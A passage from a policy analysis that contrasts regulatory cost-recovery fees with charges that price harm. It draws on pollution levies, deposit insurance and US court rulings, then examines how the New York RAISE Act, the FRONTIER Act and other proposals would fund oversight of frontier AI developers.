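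The proposal also includes a discount of up to 1 basis point for large banks that prepare for their own failure. According to Bloomberg Government's *FDIC’s Hill Plans Cuts to Bank Deposit Insurance Fund Fees* (2026), a bank could qualify by showing that it could give the FDIC quick access to its data and internal systems. The discount would reward banks for reducing the cost of a failure rather than its likelihood. On a base of $500 billion, it would be worth up to $50 million a year.

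Even a premium that matched the fund's expected claims would leave out the external costs of a bank failure. The failed bank's business customers may lose their credit, and depositors at other banks may panic.

### The base and the total

| Charge | What fixes the total? | What fixes each payer's share? | Does the bill fall if the payer becomes safer? | What would count as an error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
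| US air permit fee | The permit programme's cost | Mostly tons emitted | Yes, by nearly the full rate per ton | Collecting too little for the programme, or spending the money on something else |
| Dutch treatment levy | The cost of treating waste water | Pollution units, with fixed amounts for households and small firms | Yes, for larger firms | Collecting more or less than treatment costs |
| HSE fee for intervention | The cost of the time HSE spends on breaches | Hours spent on the firm's own case | To zero if the firm obeys the law, but no further reward | Billing a firm that was not in breach, or an hourly rate that does not match HSE's costs |
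| US deposit insurance | What the fund needs to reach its required size | A formula for the bank's risk | Yes, if the formula registers the change | Misjudging banks' risks, or letting the fund run short |

A charge that exists only to fund a public body can still change what firms do. The Dutch water boards needed money for treatment plants, and charging by the amount of pollution was a fair way to divide the bill. The charge also gave factories a reason to clean up, an effect that *A comparison of the effectiveness of incentives and directives* calls "accidental". So a charge that falls when a firm becomes safer is not necessarily an attempt to price harm.

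A legislature can use this deliberately by dividing a regulator's costs among firms according to something they reduce when they become safer. It does not need to estimate the harm. But the strength of the incentive then depends on the regulator's budget. In the state that spends $5 million on permits, a plant saves about $50 for each ton of pollution it cuts. If the state doubled its spending, the plant would save about $100 for cutting the same ton.

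## Why the two charges are confused, in policy and in law

People confuse recovering costs with pricing harm partly because some charges, such as the Dutch water levy, do both. But they also confuse the two when a charge plainly does only one. Much of the confusion comes from the slogan "the polluter pays", whose meaning has changed since the 1970s. Courts have added to the confusion by classifying charges as fees or taxes for reasons that have little to do with how the amounts are calculated.

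### What the polluter pays for

The OECD's *Guiding Principles concerning International Economic Aspects of Environmental Policies* (1972) gave the polluter-pays principle its first international wording. This recommendation to the governments of the OECD's mostly rich member countries opens with much the same problem that Pigou described, and the OECD wanted prices to reflect more closely how scarce clean air and water are. But its rule is that polluters should bear the expense of whatever measures public authorities choose in order to keep the environment "in an acceptable state", rather than pay a tax on the damage they do. The OECD also accepted that reducing pollution beyond a certain level may not be worth the cost, and it did not ask anyone to pay for the pollution that remains.

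The purpose was to stop governments from buying factories' filters for them, because that help would have given subsidised exporters an advantage over competitors. The OECD's *The Polluter-Pays Principle as It Relates to International Trade* (2002) points out that under this definition a polluter does not have to pay anything to anyone. He buys the filter, and the government does not reimburse him. The OECD's *Recommendation on the Implementation of the Polluter-Pays Principle* (1974) did allow some temporary aid to industries that would otherwise have had severe difficulties.

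In the 1980s, governments began to expect polluters to pay for more. The OECD calls the original meaning of the polluter-pays principle the "strict sense" and the later meaning the "broad sense".

| Cost | Does the polluter pay in the strict sense? | In the broad sense, at its widest? |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment to meet the government's limits | Yes | Yes |
| Public treatment of the polluter's waste | Yes | Yes |
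| Monitoring and inspection by the regulator | In some versions | Yes |
| Cleaning up after a spill | In some versions | Yes |
| Compensation for damage | No | Yes |
| A tax on the pollution that remains | No | Yes |

Suppose a paper mill's waste does $5 million of damage a year to a river and the people who use it. The government orders the mill to install equipment that costs $1 million a year and prevents $4 million of the damage, and it charges the mill $50,000 a year for inspections. In the strict sense of "polluter pays", the mill has paid in full once it has covered this $1.05 million. In the broad sense, it also owes something for the remaining $1 million of damage. An environment minister using the strict sense could therefore truthfully say that the polluter pays, even though the mill pays nothing for that remaining damage.

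The inspection bill in this example is a cost-recovery fee, which falls within the strict sense of "polluter pays". A tax on the remaining damage is a corrective charge, and only the broad sense includes it. Someone who supports "polluter pays" may therefore have either charge in mind, or both.

Laws differ in which meaning they adopt. A French law of 1995 covers the cost of measures to prevent, reduce and control pollution, while a Belgian law of 1999 on the marine environment adds the cost of repairing damage. The Rio Declaration of 1992 encourages governments to make polluters bear "the cost of pollution", which could mean the cost of the equipment, the damage or both. In 2002 the OECD found no binding international law that gave the broad sense a clear and precise basis.

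Polluters have noticed the difference even when the wording hid it. In the 1970s, the European Commission counted pollution charges among the costs that polluters should bear. At the time, governments spent the revenue mostly on removing pollution and helping polluters reduce it, so industry as a whole got its money back. Polluters stopped supporting the charges when they became ordinary taxes and the money no longer returned to industry.

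The polluter-pays principle also came up in a trade dispute in 1987. The United States taxed certain chemicals to pay for the clean-up of toxic waste sites, and it taxed imported products too. The European Economic Community objected that the imports had caused no pollution in the United States, and that only American producers could benefit from the clean-up. The panel decided that trade rules allowed a country to follow the principle in its taxes but did not require it to.

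### Charges for a licence

A government can make both charges a condition of the same licence. The imaginary chemical plant owed $300,000 for inspectors' time and $200,000 for the risk to its neighbours. If the government billed it for a single "annual licence fee" of $500,000, the plant's manager could not tell from the total that part of it depended on the chance of an explosion, and he might never work out that a better valve would save $100,000.

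The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) once charged reactor owners two different fees, one for its staff's work and one for the government's promise to cover accident damage. The holder of a reactor licence paid both to the agency that had issued it.

A charge for a licence can also be unrelated to the cost of issuing it. The Supreme Court's *Skinner v. Mid-America Pipeline Co.* (1989), a ruling on pipeline fees, mentions a 1962 law that let the president raise licence "fees" on imports to protect national security. President Ford used that law in 1975 to charge oil importers by the barrel in order to reduce oil imports, so a larger shipment would have cost more to license even if it required no more paperwork.

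### "The industry funds its regulator, so it pays for its risk"

This argument depends on an unstated premise. Written out in full, it runs:

- The industry pays everything that its regulator spends.
- What the regulator spends is the cost of the industry's risk.
- So the industry pays for its risk.

The opening premise can be true, and is roughly true of the nuclear industry in the United States. The claim about what the regulator spends is false. A regulator's budget is the cost of monitoring and reducing a risk. The cost of the risk itself is the harm that other people can still expect to suffer despite regulation.

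A regulator's budget does not measure the cost of the risk an industry imposes. Suppose ten chemical plants pay a regulator's whole budget of $3 million a year, and each still imposes $200,000 a year of expected harm on its neighbours. Without the regulator, the plants would do $10 million of expected harm a year. The regulator therefore prevents $8 million of harm for $3 million, but the neighbours still bear the other $2 million. If the legislature cuts the budget to $2 million and expected harm rises to $4 million, the plants pay $1 million less than before and do twice as much harm.

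The premise is closest to true when a public body spends the money on removing the harm, as a Dutch water board does when it treats a factory's wastewater. Inspecting a chemical plant, by contrast, makes an explosion less likely but does not repair the damage if one happens.

A defender of the argument might reply that the legislature decided how much risk was acceptable when it wrote the safety rules, so a plant that follows them owes nothing more. The OECD notes that people sometimes draw this conclusion from the strict sense of "polluter pays". It may be a reasonable view of what is fair, particularly if the plant was there before the houses. But it justifies leaving the remaining harm with the neighbours, so it cannot show that the industry already bears that harm.

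### "The fee is a tax on the technology, so it already discourages danger"

People could use this argument to defend a licensing fee or to oppose adding a corrective charge to one. It has more steps:

- The fee makes the technology more expensive.
- People therefore use less of it.
- The less they use it, the less danger there is.
- So the fee discourages danger.

A cost-recovery fee does raise costs, and higher costs usually reduce use, although the effect may be too small to notice. The Supreme Court's *National Cable Television Assn., Inc. v. United States* (1974) concerned an annual fee of 30 cents per subscriber that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) charged cable television companies. Subscriptions cost about $5 a month, so the fee was about half of 1 percent of what subscribers paid. A few households might have given up cable if the companies had passed the fee on, but the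 FCC was trying to recover its costs, not to reduce any harm from watching television.

The argument fails because less use does not necessarily mean less danger. Suppose a well-run plant earns $250,000 a year and imposes $20,000 of expected harm, while a badly run one earns $2 million and imposes $1 million. A flat annual fee of $300,000 closes the well-run plant and leaves the other open. If the badly run plant then expands to serve the closed plant's customers, the industry may end up smaller and more dangerous. Under a corrective charge, the well-run plant would pay $20,000 and stay in business, while its rival would owe $1 million until it bought better equipment.

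Customers may also switch to an alternative that is not subject to the fee. If a heavy charge on oil pipelines led companies to move oil by truck, for example, the country might have fewer pipeline leaks and more road accidents.

A fixed fee does not make plants more careful, whether or not it causes some to close or customers to leave. At most, it can reduce the number of plants, which helps only if the ones that close were doing more harm than good.

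The claim does hold for some kinds of harm. A litre of petrol releases almost the same amount of carbon dioxide in any car, so burning less of it reduces emissions nearly in proportion, and a tax on petrol works much like a tax on carbon dioxide. But an owner can change the chance of an explosion or a spill without changing how much he produces.

### How American courts separate fees from taxes

The US Constitution gives Congress the power to tax. An agency can charge only what Congress has authorised, and its general authority comes from the 1952 statute in which Congress encouraged agencies to charge for services. Defenders of a charge under that statute therefore have a reason to call it a fee, and opponents have a reason to call it a tax. Because they are arguing about who had the power to impose the charge, neither side has to show whether the amount matches the harm the payer does.

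The cable television case shows how much this question can differ from the economic one. The FCC's fees had covered only about a quarter of its budget, and congressional committees wanted them to cover all of it. The agency estimated that regulating cable would cost $1,145,400 a year and set the 30-cent fee to raise $1,145,000. By the four questions used for other charges, this was purely a cost-recovery fee.

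The Supreme Court told the FCC to reconsider the fee. Justice William Douglas wrote that a fee pays for a benefit that the payer receives and the rest of society does not, such as permission to practise medicine. He assumed that some of the FCC's work on cable benefited the public, since otherwise the whole scheme of regulation would have failed. The 1952 statute allowed only fees, so the FCC could not use it to charge the companies for that work. Douglas read the statute narrowly to avoid deciding whether Congress could give an agency the power to tax.

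Five justices joined this ruling and two dissented. According to the Environmental Law Reporter (1974), the majority accepted an annual fee but not the way the FCC had set its level, whereas the dissenters thought the statute could not justify any charge on a whole industry. The Court was stricter in *FPC v. New England Power Co.* (1974), which it decided together with the cable case. It rejected the Federal Power Commission's annual charges on the companies it regulated, because the statute allows a fee only when someone applies for an agency's services or receives a specific benefit.

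Douglas also treated charges that a lawmaker makes heavy to discourage an activity as taxes. His tax category therefore confusingly includes both corrective charges and the part of a cost-recovery fee that pays for protecting the public. Anyone who learned to classify charges from this case could easily conclude that recovering a regulator's full costs is much the same as pricing harm.

The economic argument for charging a plant for its inspections also conflicts with Douglas's reasoning. He thought the public should pay for some of the regulator's work because the public benefits from it. Polinsky and Shavell's argument suggests that a plant should pay for the inspections it makes necessary, whoever benefits. Douglas was interpreting a statute about fees, not working out the best charge, so this conflict does not make him wrong.

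The cable ruling helps explain why a reactor owner gets two kinds of bill. The 1952 statute covers the NRC's licence reviews, but the agency needed separate permission from Congress to charge annual fees. In 1986 Congress told it to recover a third of its budget, and later raised the share. Some of those charged went to court. A Justice Department brief (1988) records their argument that the new law was constitutional only if it covered specific services to identifiable beneficiaries. That reading would again have limited the NRC to the fees the cable ruling allowed.

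### Can a carbon tax be a user fee?

Some people also want to use the 1952 statute to do much more than recover costs. Elliott, a former general counsel of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), argues in *EPA's Existing Authority to Impose a Carbon "Tax"* that the agency could use it to charge for carbon dioxide without new legislation. Elliott reasons that the charge would technically be a user fee, because companies would be paying to dispose of their waste in air that belongs to the public.

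The cable ruling makes this ingenious argument hard to sustain. The Court held that the measure of a fee under the statute is "value to the recipient". The value of being allowed to pollute is what the polluter saves by not cleaning up, which can differ greatly from the harm. If a power company would have to spend $80 to avoid emitting a ton of carbon dioxide, permission to emit it is worth $80 to the company, whether the ton does $20 of damage or $200. A fee that followed the statute would therefore be a kind of rent. If the EPA instead set the charge equal to the damage, to discourage emissions, the charge would closely resemble those that Douglas called taxes.

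### Pipelines, telephones and tariffs

Congress can avoid most of these problems by being explicit. In 1986 it told the Secretary of Transportation to charge pipeline operators for the whole cost of two federal safety programmes. It let the Secretary base the charge on miles of pipe, volume-miles (the amount carried multiplied by the distance), revenue or some combination, and capped the total at 105 percent of that year's appropriations for the programmes.

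After consulting the industry's trade associations, the Secretary based the fees on pipeline miles. About a third of those who later commented on the fees objected to this choice, and some argued that volume-miles would be a better measure of use. Volume-miles might also have tracked danger better, since a wider pipe can spill more oil. The Secretary kept to miles because they were easy to administer, and because long, narrow pipelines take at least as much enforcement work as short, wide ones.

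The first year's rates were $23.99 a mile for gas and $6.41 for hazardous liquids. The rates differed because the Secretary had assigned most of the programmes' costs to gas and divided each share by the miles of pipe, not because he judged gas nearly four times as dangerous. He also exempted the smallest operators because billing them would have cost more than they owed. The exemption makes sense for recovering costs, but a few miles of pipe under a town could do a great deal of harm.

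Mid-America Pipeline paid $53,023.52 under protest, at a rate of $6.41 a mile. It argued that the fee was really a tax and that Congress may delegate its taxing power only under especially strict limits. In 1989 the Supreme Court unanimously held that delegating the power to tax need only meet the ordinary test, which is whether Congress has given an agency enough guidance for a court to tell if the agency has obeyed. The pipeline law easily met that test. The Court read the cable ruling as requiring only that Congress make its intention clear when it wants regulated companies to pay for benefits to the public.

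The justices therefore did not need to decide whether the pipeline charge was a fee or a tax, and they declined to. The Los Angeles Times nevertheless ran the headline *Justices Rule User Fees Are Not Taxes, Averting $22-Billion Budget Headache*. The ruling did remove a threat to user fees across the government, but it did so by making the distinction between fees and taxes irrelevant to that dispute.

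In *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, the case on telephone subsidies, the Supreme Court (2025) followed the pipeline ruling and called the distinction between fees and taxes "a morass". The FCC sets the charge by dividing the expected cost of the subsidies and their administration by the revenue it expects carriers to earn. For the first quarter of 2022 the rate was 25.2 percent, so a carrier expecting $100 million of revenue owed $25.2 million. The parties and the courts disagreed about whether these payments were fees or taxes. In the lower court the FCC argued that they were fees, but according to the Congressional Research Service, the judges said they had none of the characteristics of fees. At the Supreme Court, the carriers' trade associations called them fees, the challengers called them taxes, and the government found the matter ambiguous but was willing to assume they were taxes.

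The justices gave two other examples of charges that are hard to classify, the Comptroller of the Currency's assessments on banks and the payments for deposit insurance. Both are much easier to classify by how the amounts are set, because the assessments are cost-recovery fees and the insurance payments are closer to risk-priced premiums. Lawyers find them difficult because classification under the cable ruling depends on who benefits, and a stable banking system benefits banks, depositors and everyone else.

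Justice Neil Gorsuch, in dissent, would also have asked whether a charge covers a cost that the payer imposes. This is closer to an economist's approach. Taken literally, though, his test would cover a neighbour's burnt house as well as an inspector's time, so a corrective charge might count as a fee. Douglas's opinion suggests it would not. The majority thought Gorsuch's test would not clear up the confusion, and gave examples of charges that could fall into either category under it.

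The most recent ruling concerns whether an official's power to regulate something includes the power to tax it. In 2025 President Trump imposed tariffs under a 1977 emergency law that allows a president to "regulate" imports in response to a foreign threat. The duties were 25 percent on most goods from Canada and Mexico, and at least 10 percent on goods from all trading partners. Lower courts ruled against the tariffs but put their decisions on hold (Congressional Research Service, 2026), so importers kept paying until the Supreme Court ruled on February 20, 2026.

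In the Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), six justices held that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not authorise tariffs. They accepted that a tax can regulate, but reasoned that a power to regulate does not necessarily include a power to tax. The government could not name any statute in which a power to regulate included a power to tax. When Congress grants both powers, it does so separately and expressly. Three of the six, including Chief Justice John Roberts, also relied on a doctrine that requires clear authorisation for powers of great economic and political importance. The other three thought an ordinary reading of the Act was enough.

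The ruling should not affect ordinary licensing fees, which have their own statutes. It makes it harder to price harm for an agency that has only a general power to regulate, which could include a future AI regulator. Such an agency could correctly argue that a corrective charge is a form of regulation, but the Court has now said that this is not enough.

### A charge for past harm in California

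California has treated similar charges as fees in one decade and as taxes in another. Since voters passed Proposition 13 in 1978, raising a state tax has required a two-thirds vote in both houses of the legislature. In 1991 a simple majority of the legislature passed a law that charged companies responsible for lead in the environment, such as paint makers. The money paid for a programme that tested children for lead poisoning and arranged care for those who had it. Sinclair Paint, which had paid about $98,000, sued for a refund, arguing that the charge was an illegal tax.

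In 1997 the California Supreme Court decided that the charge was a fee. The court reasoned that a state may make companies bear the cost of reducing the harm their products have done, just as it may make them pay for inspections. It added that a large enough charge would discourage companies from selling dangerous products and encourage them to develop safer ones. Sinclair could still try to prove that it had paid more than the programme reasonably cost, or that its products had not caused the harm.

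This charge most resembles damages that an industry pays as a group, and it fits neither of the main categories well. The total depended on what the state spent, but the state spent the money on injured children, not on supervising paint factories. A company could not reduce whatever part of its share reflected paint it had sold long ago. The court's point about discouraging dangerous products is therefore right only if companies expect the state to charge them in the same way for what they sell now.

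In 2010 Californians voted for Proposition 26, which treats every state charge as a tax unless it falls within a short list of exceptions. One exception covers the reasonable cost of issuing licences and carrying out inspections and audits, but none covers repairing the harm caused by a payer's products. The state must also prove that a fee is no higher than needed to cover its reasonable costs, and that it has divided those costs fairly among the payers. A new charge like the one on lead would now probably need a two-thirds vote, even if the legislature calculated it the same way.

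### Canada's carbon charge

Canadian law distinguishes regulatory charges from taxes, and the regulatory category is broad enough to include both cost-recovery fees and charges that price external harm. A 2018 federal law imposed one charge on fuels and another on large industrial plants' emissions above a set limit. Three provinces challenged the law, and the Supreme Court of Canada upheld it six to three in 2021.

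One objection was that the charges were unconstitutional taxes. The majority replied that they were regulatory charges, which a government may use either to pay for a regulatory scheme or to change people's behaviour. A charge meant to change behaviour need not match the scheme's costs, since a government that could collect only its administrative expenses could not set the price high enough to reduce emissions. Nor did the government have to spend the money on the scheme, because the charge was connected to the scheme by its effect on behaviour.

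Canada's carbon price started at $20 a ton of carbon dioxide in 2019 and was due to rise by $10 a year to $50 in 2022. The government returned the proceeds to the provinces they came from, mostly as payments to households. Under Douglas's reasoning in the cable case, a charge that a legislature sets high enough to discourage an activity is in the nature of a tax. A Canadian court can find that the same charge is not a tax because it discourages the activity.

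## What frontier AI fees in current laws and bills pay for

The fees that American lawmakers have written for frontier AI developers, one in New York law and one in a bill in Congress, pay for administration. Neither fee depends on how likely a developer's models are to cause a catastrophe. One covers much more of the regulator's work than the other, but both come with a duty to register rather than a licence that an official could refuse.

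### New York's assessment

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Act covers any model trained with more than 10^26 operations if a company develops, deploys or operates it at least partly in the state. A developer is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million of revenue in the previous calendar year. Large frontier developers have extra duties, such as publishing and following a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The Act defines these as risks that a model will contribute, in certain ways, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident.

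The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) sets out the fee in section 1428. A large frontier developer may not operate a frontier model in New York until it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the state's costs. The Department of Financial Services divides "all direct and indirect costs" of administering the Act among these developers "in pro rata shares". The total therefore depends on what the regulator spends, not on the $1 billion threshold for a catastrophe.

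The New York Department of Financial Services already works this way with banks and insurers. It regulates more than 3,000 financial institutions, and its assessments on them pay for its whole budget. Under *Billing and assessment process* in the N.Y. Comp. Codes R. & Regs., a bank receives four quarterly bills based on the banking division's estimated budget and a final bill based on what the division actually spent. If the department billed AI developers the same way, and spent $9 million after estimating $10 million, it would owe them a total of $1 million.

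The state budget includes $10.4 million for carrying out the Act, according to *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ*, a Ukrainian news report from Finance.ua. The money is for computer systems and staff, though the state had not yet announced how large the office would be. It is unclear whether developers will have to repay the whole amount, but it gives an idea of the scale. If five developers split it equally, each would owe $2.08 million. If one of them left New York and the office's costs stayed the same, the other four would each owe $2.6 million, a quarter more. In the nuclear industry, which has many more fee payers, the closure of one reactor hardly affects the bills of the other 94.

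Large developers will also pay for work that others create. Smaller frontier developers must also report serious safety incidents, and members of the public may report them. The office must review the developers' reports, run the reporting system and publish an annual report from 2028. These tasks are all part of administering the Act, but only large developers pay the assessment, so a company with $499 million in revenue would owe nothing even if it filed ten incident reports.

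Some oversight probably falls outside the assessment. The state's Attorney General can sue for penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and announced an AI enforcement unit in November 2026. The assessment is for the department's administrative costs, so taxpayers will presumably fund that unit. New York has also set up a centre at Binghamton University to evaluate advanced AI systems and help review developers' safety plans. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that the centre is backed by $55 million in donations and capital. If the centre does much of the technical work without charging the office, developers will pay for less of their own supervision than "direct and indirect costs" suggests.

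### What the shares could depend on

The Act requires the department to divide the costs "pro rata" but does not specify a charge base, which could be revenue, computing power or the number of developers. The department does not appear to have chosen one by late November 2026. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, a compliance guide from around then, mentions the payments but gives neither a base nor a rate. The office that administers the Act could set a base through its power to write implementing rules.

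The choice could matter a lot to individual developers. Suppose three of them share the $10.4 million. A search company has $300 billion of revenue, mostly from advertising, and spends $30 billion a year on AI. A specialist AI company has $95 billion of revenue and spends $60 billion. A newcomer has $5 billion of revenue and spends $10 billion. The newcomer has had a series of safety incidents and takes up 60 percent of the office's time, while the other two take up 20 percent each.

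| Charge base | Search company | Specialist | Newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | $3.47 million | $3.47 million | $3.47 million |
| Revenue, counting affiliates | $7.80 million | $2.47 million | $0.13 million |
| Spending on AI | $3.12 million | $6.24 million | $1.04 million |
| Hours of the office's work | $2.08 million | $2.08 million | $6.24 million |

A fee based on revenue would be easy to administer because the department already needs revenue figures to decide which developers count as large. But the search company would then pay three-quarters of the cost of supervising AI because of its advertising revenue. Charging by the hour would come closest to making each developer pay for the regulatory work it causes, which is the principle behind the service fees for nuclear plants.

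The department has faced a similar choice with cryptocurrency firms. CryptoSlate's *Crypto Law Profile* explains that part of these firms' annual assessment depends on the value of the currency they hold for customers and on their number of transactions in New York. A comparable base for AI might be the number of users in the state. Usage is somewhat related to danger, since a model with more users has more chances to help a criminal. But the Act also covers models that a developer uses only internally, and one of those could escape the developer's control without having any customers in New York.

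If New York wanted a fee base that rewards safety, as the Dutch water boards did, incident reports would be a bad choice because developers would have a reason to hide incidents. Suppose the office divided the $10.4 million according to the number of incidents each developer reported. A developer that reported 4 of the year's 20 incidents would owe $2.08 million, and reporting a fifth would add about $396,000. The maximum penalty for a first failure to report is $1 million. Leaving aside its reputation and any other liability, the developer would expect to save money by hiding the incident if it thought the chance of discovery was below about 40 percent. The Act relies on developers to report their own incidents within 72 hours, so such a charge could deprive the office of the information it most needs.

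Basing the fee on a measure that developers cannot easily manipulate, such as the number of serious faults outside examiners find, would work better. The size of the reward would still depend on the office's budget, as it does with air permits.

### Europe's fee for supervising large platforms

The nearest digital precedent is the European Union's Digital Services Act, a law on illegal content and other risks on online services. The European Commission supervises the largest platforms and search engines under the Act and charges them an annual fee for this. The fees together cover the Commission's estimated costs, and each service's share depends mainly on its average number of monthly users in the EU, but no company pays more than 0.05 percent of its worldwide net profit in the previous financial year.

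The limit favors companies that make little or no profit. A company with $20 billion of profit pays at most $10 million, while a company that made a loss pays nothing, however many users it has and however much work it gives the Commission. If the Commission still needs the same total, profitable companies or taxpayers have to cover the difference.

The same limit would distort a fee on frontier AI even more, because a developer can spend more on training models than it earns from selling them. Suppose the search company in the example made a $100 billion profit and the other two developers made losses. The search company's limit would be $50 million, so it could pay the whole $10.4 million. The newcomer would pay nothing despite taking up most of the office's time. If all three made losses, the office would have no fee income.

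It can be reasonable to consider ability to pay, and American regulators sometimes do so by giving small firms discounts. But profit is a poor measure of a company's size or resources when it is investing heavily. A developer that raises $30 billion from investors and spends it all on computers may report a large loss and still easily pay a $2 million fee. New York's threshold avoids this problem by using revenue, although a well-funded developer that has not yet sold anything still falls below it.

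A fee cap tied to net income also has the strange effect that safety spending lowers the fee only as much as any other spending would. Suppose a developer whose fee is at the cap spends another $100 million on testing its models. Its profit falls by $100 million, so its fee falls by $50,000. The fee would fall by the same amount if the developer spent the money on advertising.

### Registration and permission

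New York's disclosure statement contains very little about AI. A developer lists its names and addresses, its main owners and three contacts for officials. It renews the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or the model changes hands. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*, a local radio report, aptly describes this process as registering.

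The requirement is a little like licensing because a developer may not operate until it has filed a statement, but section 1428 does not let officials reject a complete statement because they think the developer's models are too dangerous. By contrast, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can refuse to license a reactor, and the Food and Drug Administration can refuse to approve a drug. New York can punish a developer that breaks its own safety plan, but the developer does not need the state's approval for the plan first.

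An official can check a list of owners in an afternoon, whereas deciding whether a model is safe enough to release might take a team of specialists months. The nuclear regulator's cap for reviewing some applications to build and operate a reactor reflects 85,000 hours of staff time. If New York began approving models before release and kept its promise to recover all its costs from developers, the assessment would probably rise sharply. It would still be a cost-recovery fee, because the increase would cover a more expensive examination.

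State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced a proposal in late October 2026 that would move closer to licensing. According to StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026), it would require state-licensed examiners to evaluate developers' safety practices and risk assessments. The state could also limit the computing power a developer uses for training and automated AI research, if necessary to reduce catastrophic risks. That power is closer to withholding permission than anything in the current Act, though examiners, not developers, would hold the licences.

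The proposal would cover companies that have spent more than $1 billion developing frontier models over three years, partly to include well-funded companies that have not released a product. If the legislature adds the new duties to the same article of state law, the existing assessment could pay for administering them without a new fee. More companies might share the cost, but each could still owe more than under the current Act because the office would have more to do.

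### The FRONTIER Act and its private auditors

The federal bill's fee is narrower than New York's. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, proposed the FRONTIER Act in July 2026 with five cosponsors from both parties, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Section 4(k) of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require large developers to file almost the same information as in New York and renew it every year. The Commerce Department would charge them fees "sufficient to offset the expenses of administering this subsection".

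New York's assessment covers the cost of administering a whole article of state law, but the federal fee covers only one subsection, which deals with registration. The federal fee could pay for collecting the statements and publishing a list of the developers that have filed them, but not for writing the minimum requirements for safety plans or reviewing incident reports, because those duties are in other parts of the bill. The bill also doesn't specify how to divide the fee among developers, or even that the shares should be pro rata.

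If ten developers registered and processing their statements cost $400,000 a year, each would pay $40,000 under an equal split. The bill would penalize a developer that failed to register or pay $10,000 for each day, so after four days the penalties would equal the fee.

Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June that Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had released an earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, which would have overridden state AI laws for three years. That draft combined powers to charge fees with an authorisation of $100 million a year. An authorisation permits Congress to spend money later but does not provide any. If federal oversight cost that much, the $400,000 from the registration fee in the example would cover 0.4 percent of it, and taxpayers would have to fund most of the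 rest unless Congress created other charges.

The FRONTIER Act's sponsors also want national standards so that rules don't vary from state to state. If Congress adopted the bill and overrode New York's assessment, large developers could pay a share of the cost of keeping a register instead of a share of an entire office's costs.

The larger cost to developers would probably come from private auditors. Every large developer would have to hire an outside auditor once a year to check whether it had followed its safety plan. A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion of revenue and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years, would also have to hire an independent verification organisation. This private body, licensed by the Commerce Department, would judge whether the developer's plan and safety measures were adequate. Officials could refuse or revoke the licence, but it would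 belong to the verification organisation rather than the developer.

A developer pays these organisations for a service, so the payment is neither a government fee nor a corrective charge. The amount could still depend partly on risk, because the verification organisation would decide how often to report based on how severe the developer's catastrophic risks were and how they were changing, with at least one report every six months. If each report cost $5 million, a developer that became safe enough to need two reports a year instead of four would pay $10 million instead of $20 million. The saving would equal the cost of two reports, whether the developer's improvements had prevented $20 million of expected harm or $2 billion.

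The worry that regulators will favour the companies that pay them is also more serious under this arrangement than it is for nuclear power. An AI developer could choose among licensed organisations and might prefer one that reported rarely and found few problems, whereas a reactor owner cannot switch to a more lenient regulator. The bill has some protections against this. Organisations would have to show that they were independent of the AI industry and disclose their funding sources. They could also lose their licences if models they had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless they had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. A developer could not make the auditor's payment for the yearly compliance audit depend on the result.

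These rules may deter an organisation from approving an obviously unsafe developer. They seem less likely to prevent small favours in borderline cases, especially if only a few developers are large enough to need the service and losing one client would ruin the organisation. Having developers pay into a common fund and a public body choose the auditors could reduce the problem.

The bill would require a verification organisation to consider whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and magnitude of both. This comparison is much like the one behind a corrective charge, but the result would not affect what the developer owed the government. Two very large developers could pay the same registration fee even if one passed easily and the other only just passed.

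If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its supporters would have to reintroduce it. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November and that the new Congress's AI policy is unclear. The bill's sponsor is a Republican, but its cosponsors include Trahan, a Democrat, so a version of it could survive the change in control.

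### Charter fees and a levy on spending

Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, has proposed something much closer to a licence. Her National AI Charter Act is so far only a framework, released in October 2026. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), an AI company worth at least $1 billion would need approval from Congress, and a smaller one would need a charter from a new federal authority. Companies would have to seek approval again every ten years, and high-risk systems would need federal approval before release.

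Charter fees would fund the new authority. The government could refuse a charter to a developer with a dangerous model, but two developers that both received charters could pay the same fee even if they posed very different risks.

It is also unclear who would pay most of the money. The authority would issue charters only to companies worth less than $1 billion, but it would oversee compliance and manage federal testing for larger companies too. If fees came only from the charters it issued, small companies would pay for supervising large ones. Congress would probably want the authority to charge every chartered company. The authority would also need yearly fees or another steady source of income, because fees from applications that arrive once a decade would not reliably cover permanent staff.

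Lawmakers could instead set a rate, so that the total would not be tied to a budget. If every developer paid 0.05 percent of its capital spending on AI into a common fund for safety assessments, a developer that spent $40 billion on chips and data centres would pay $20 million, and five such developers would pay $100 million in total. The European cap uses the same rate, but a company that is losing money while it builds data centres owes nothing under the European rule, whereas it would be one of the largest contributors under a levy on capital spending.

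Capital spending would be a crude guide to danger, though it may be a better one than profit because companies need a lot of computing power to train the most capable models. A developer would pay the same $20 million whether it used its computers to train a more dangerous model or to test whether an existing model was safe. If chip prices doubled, the levy would double even if developers bought the same number of chips.

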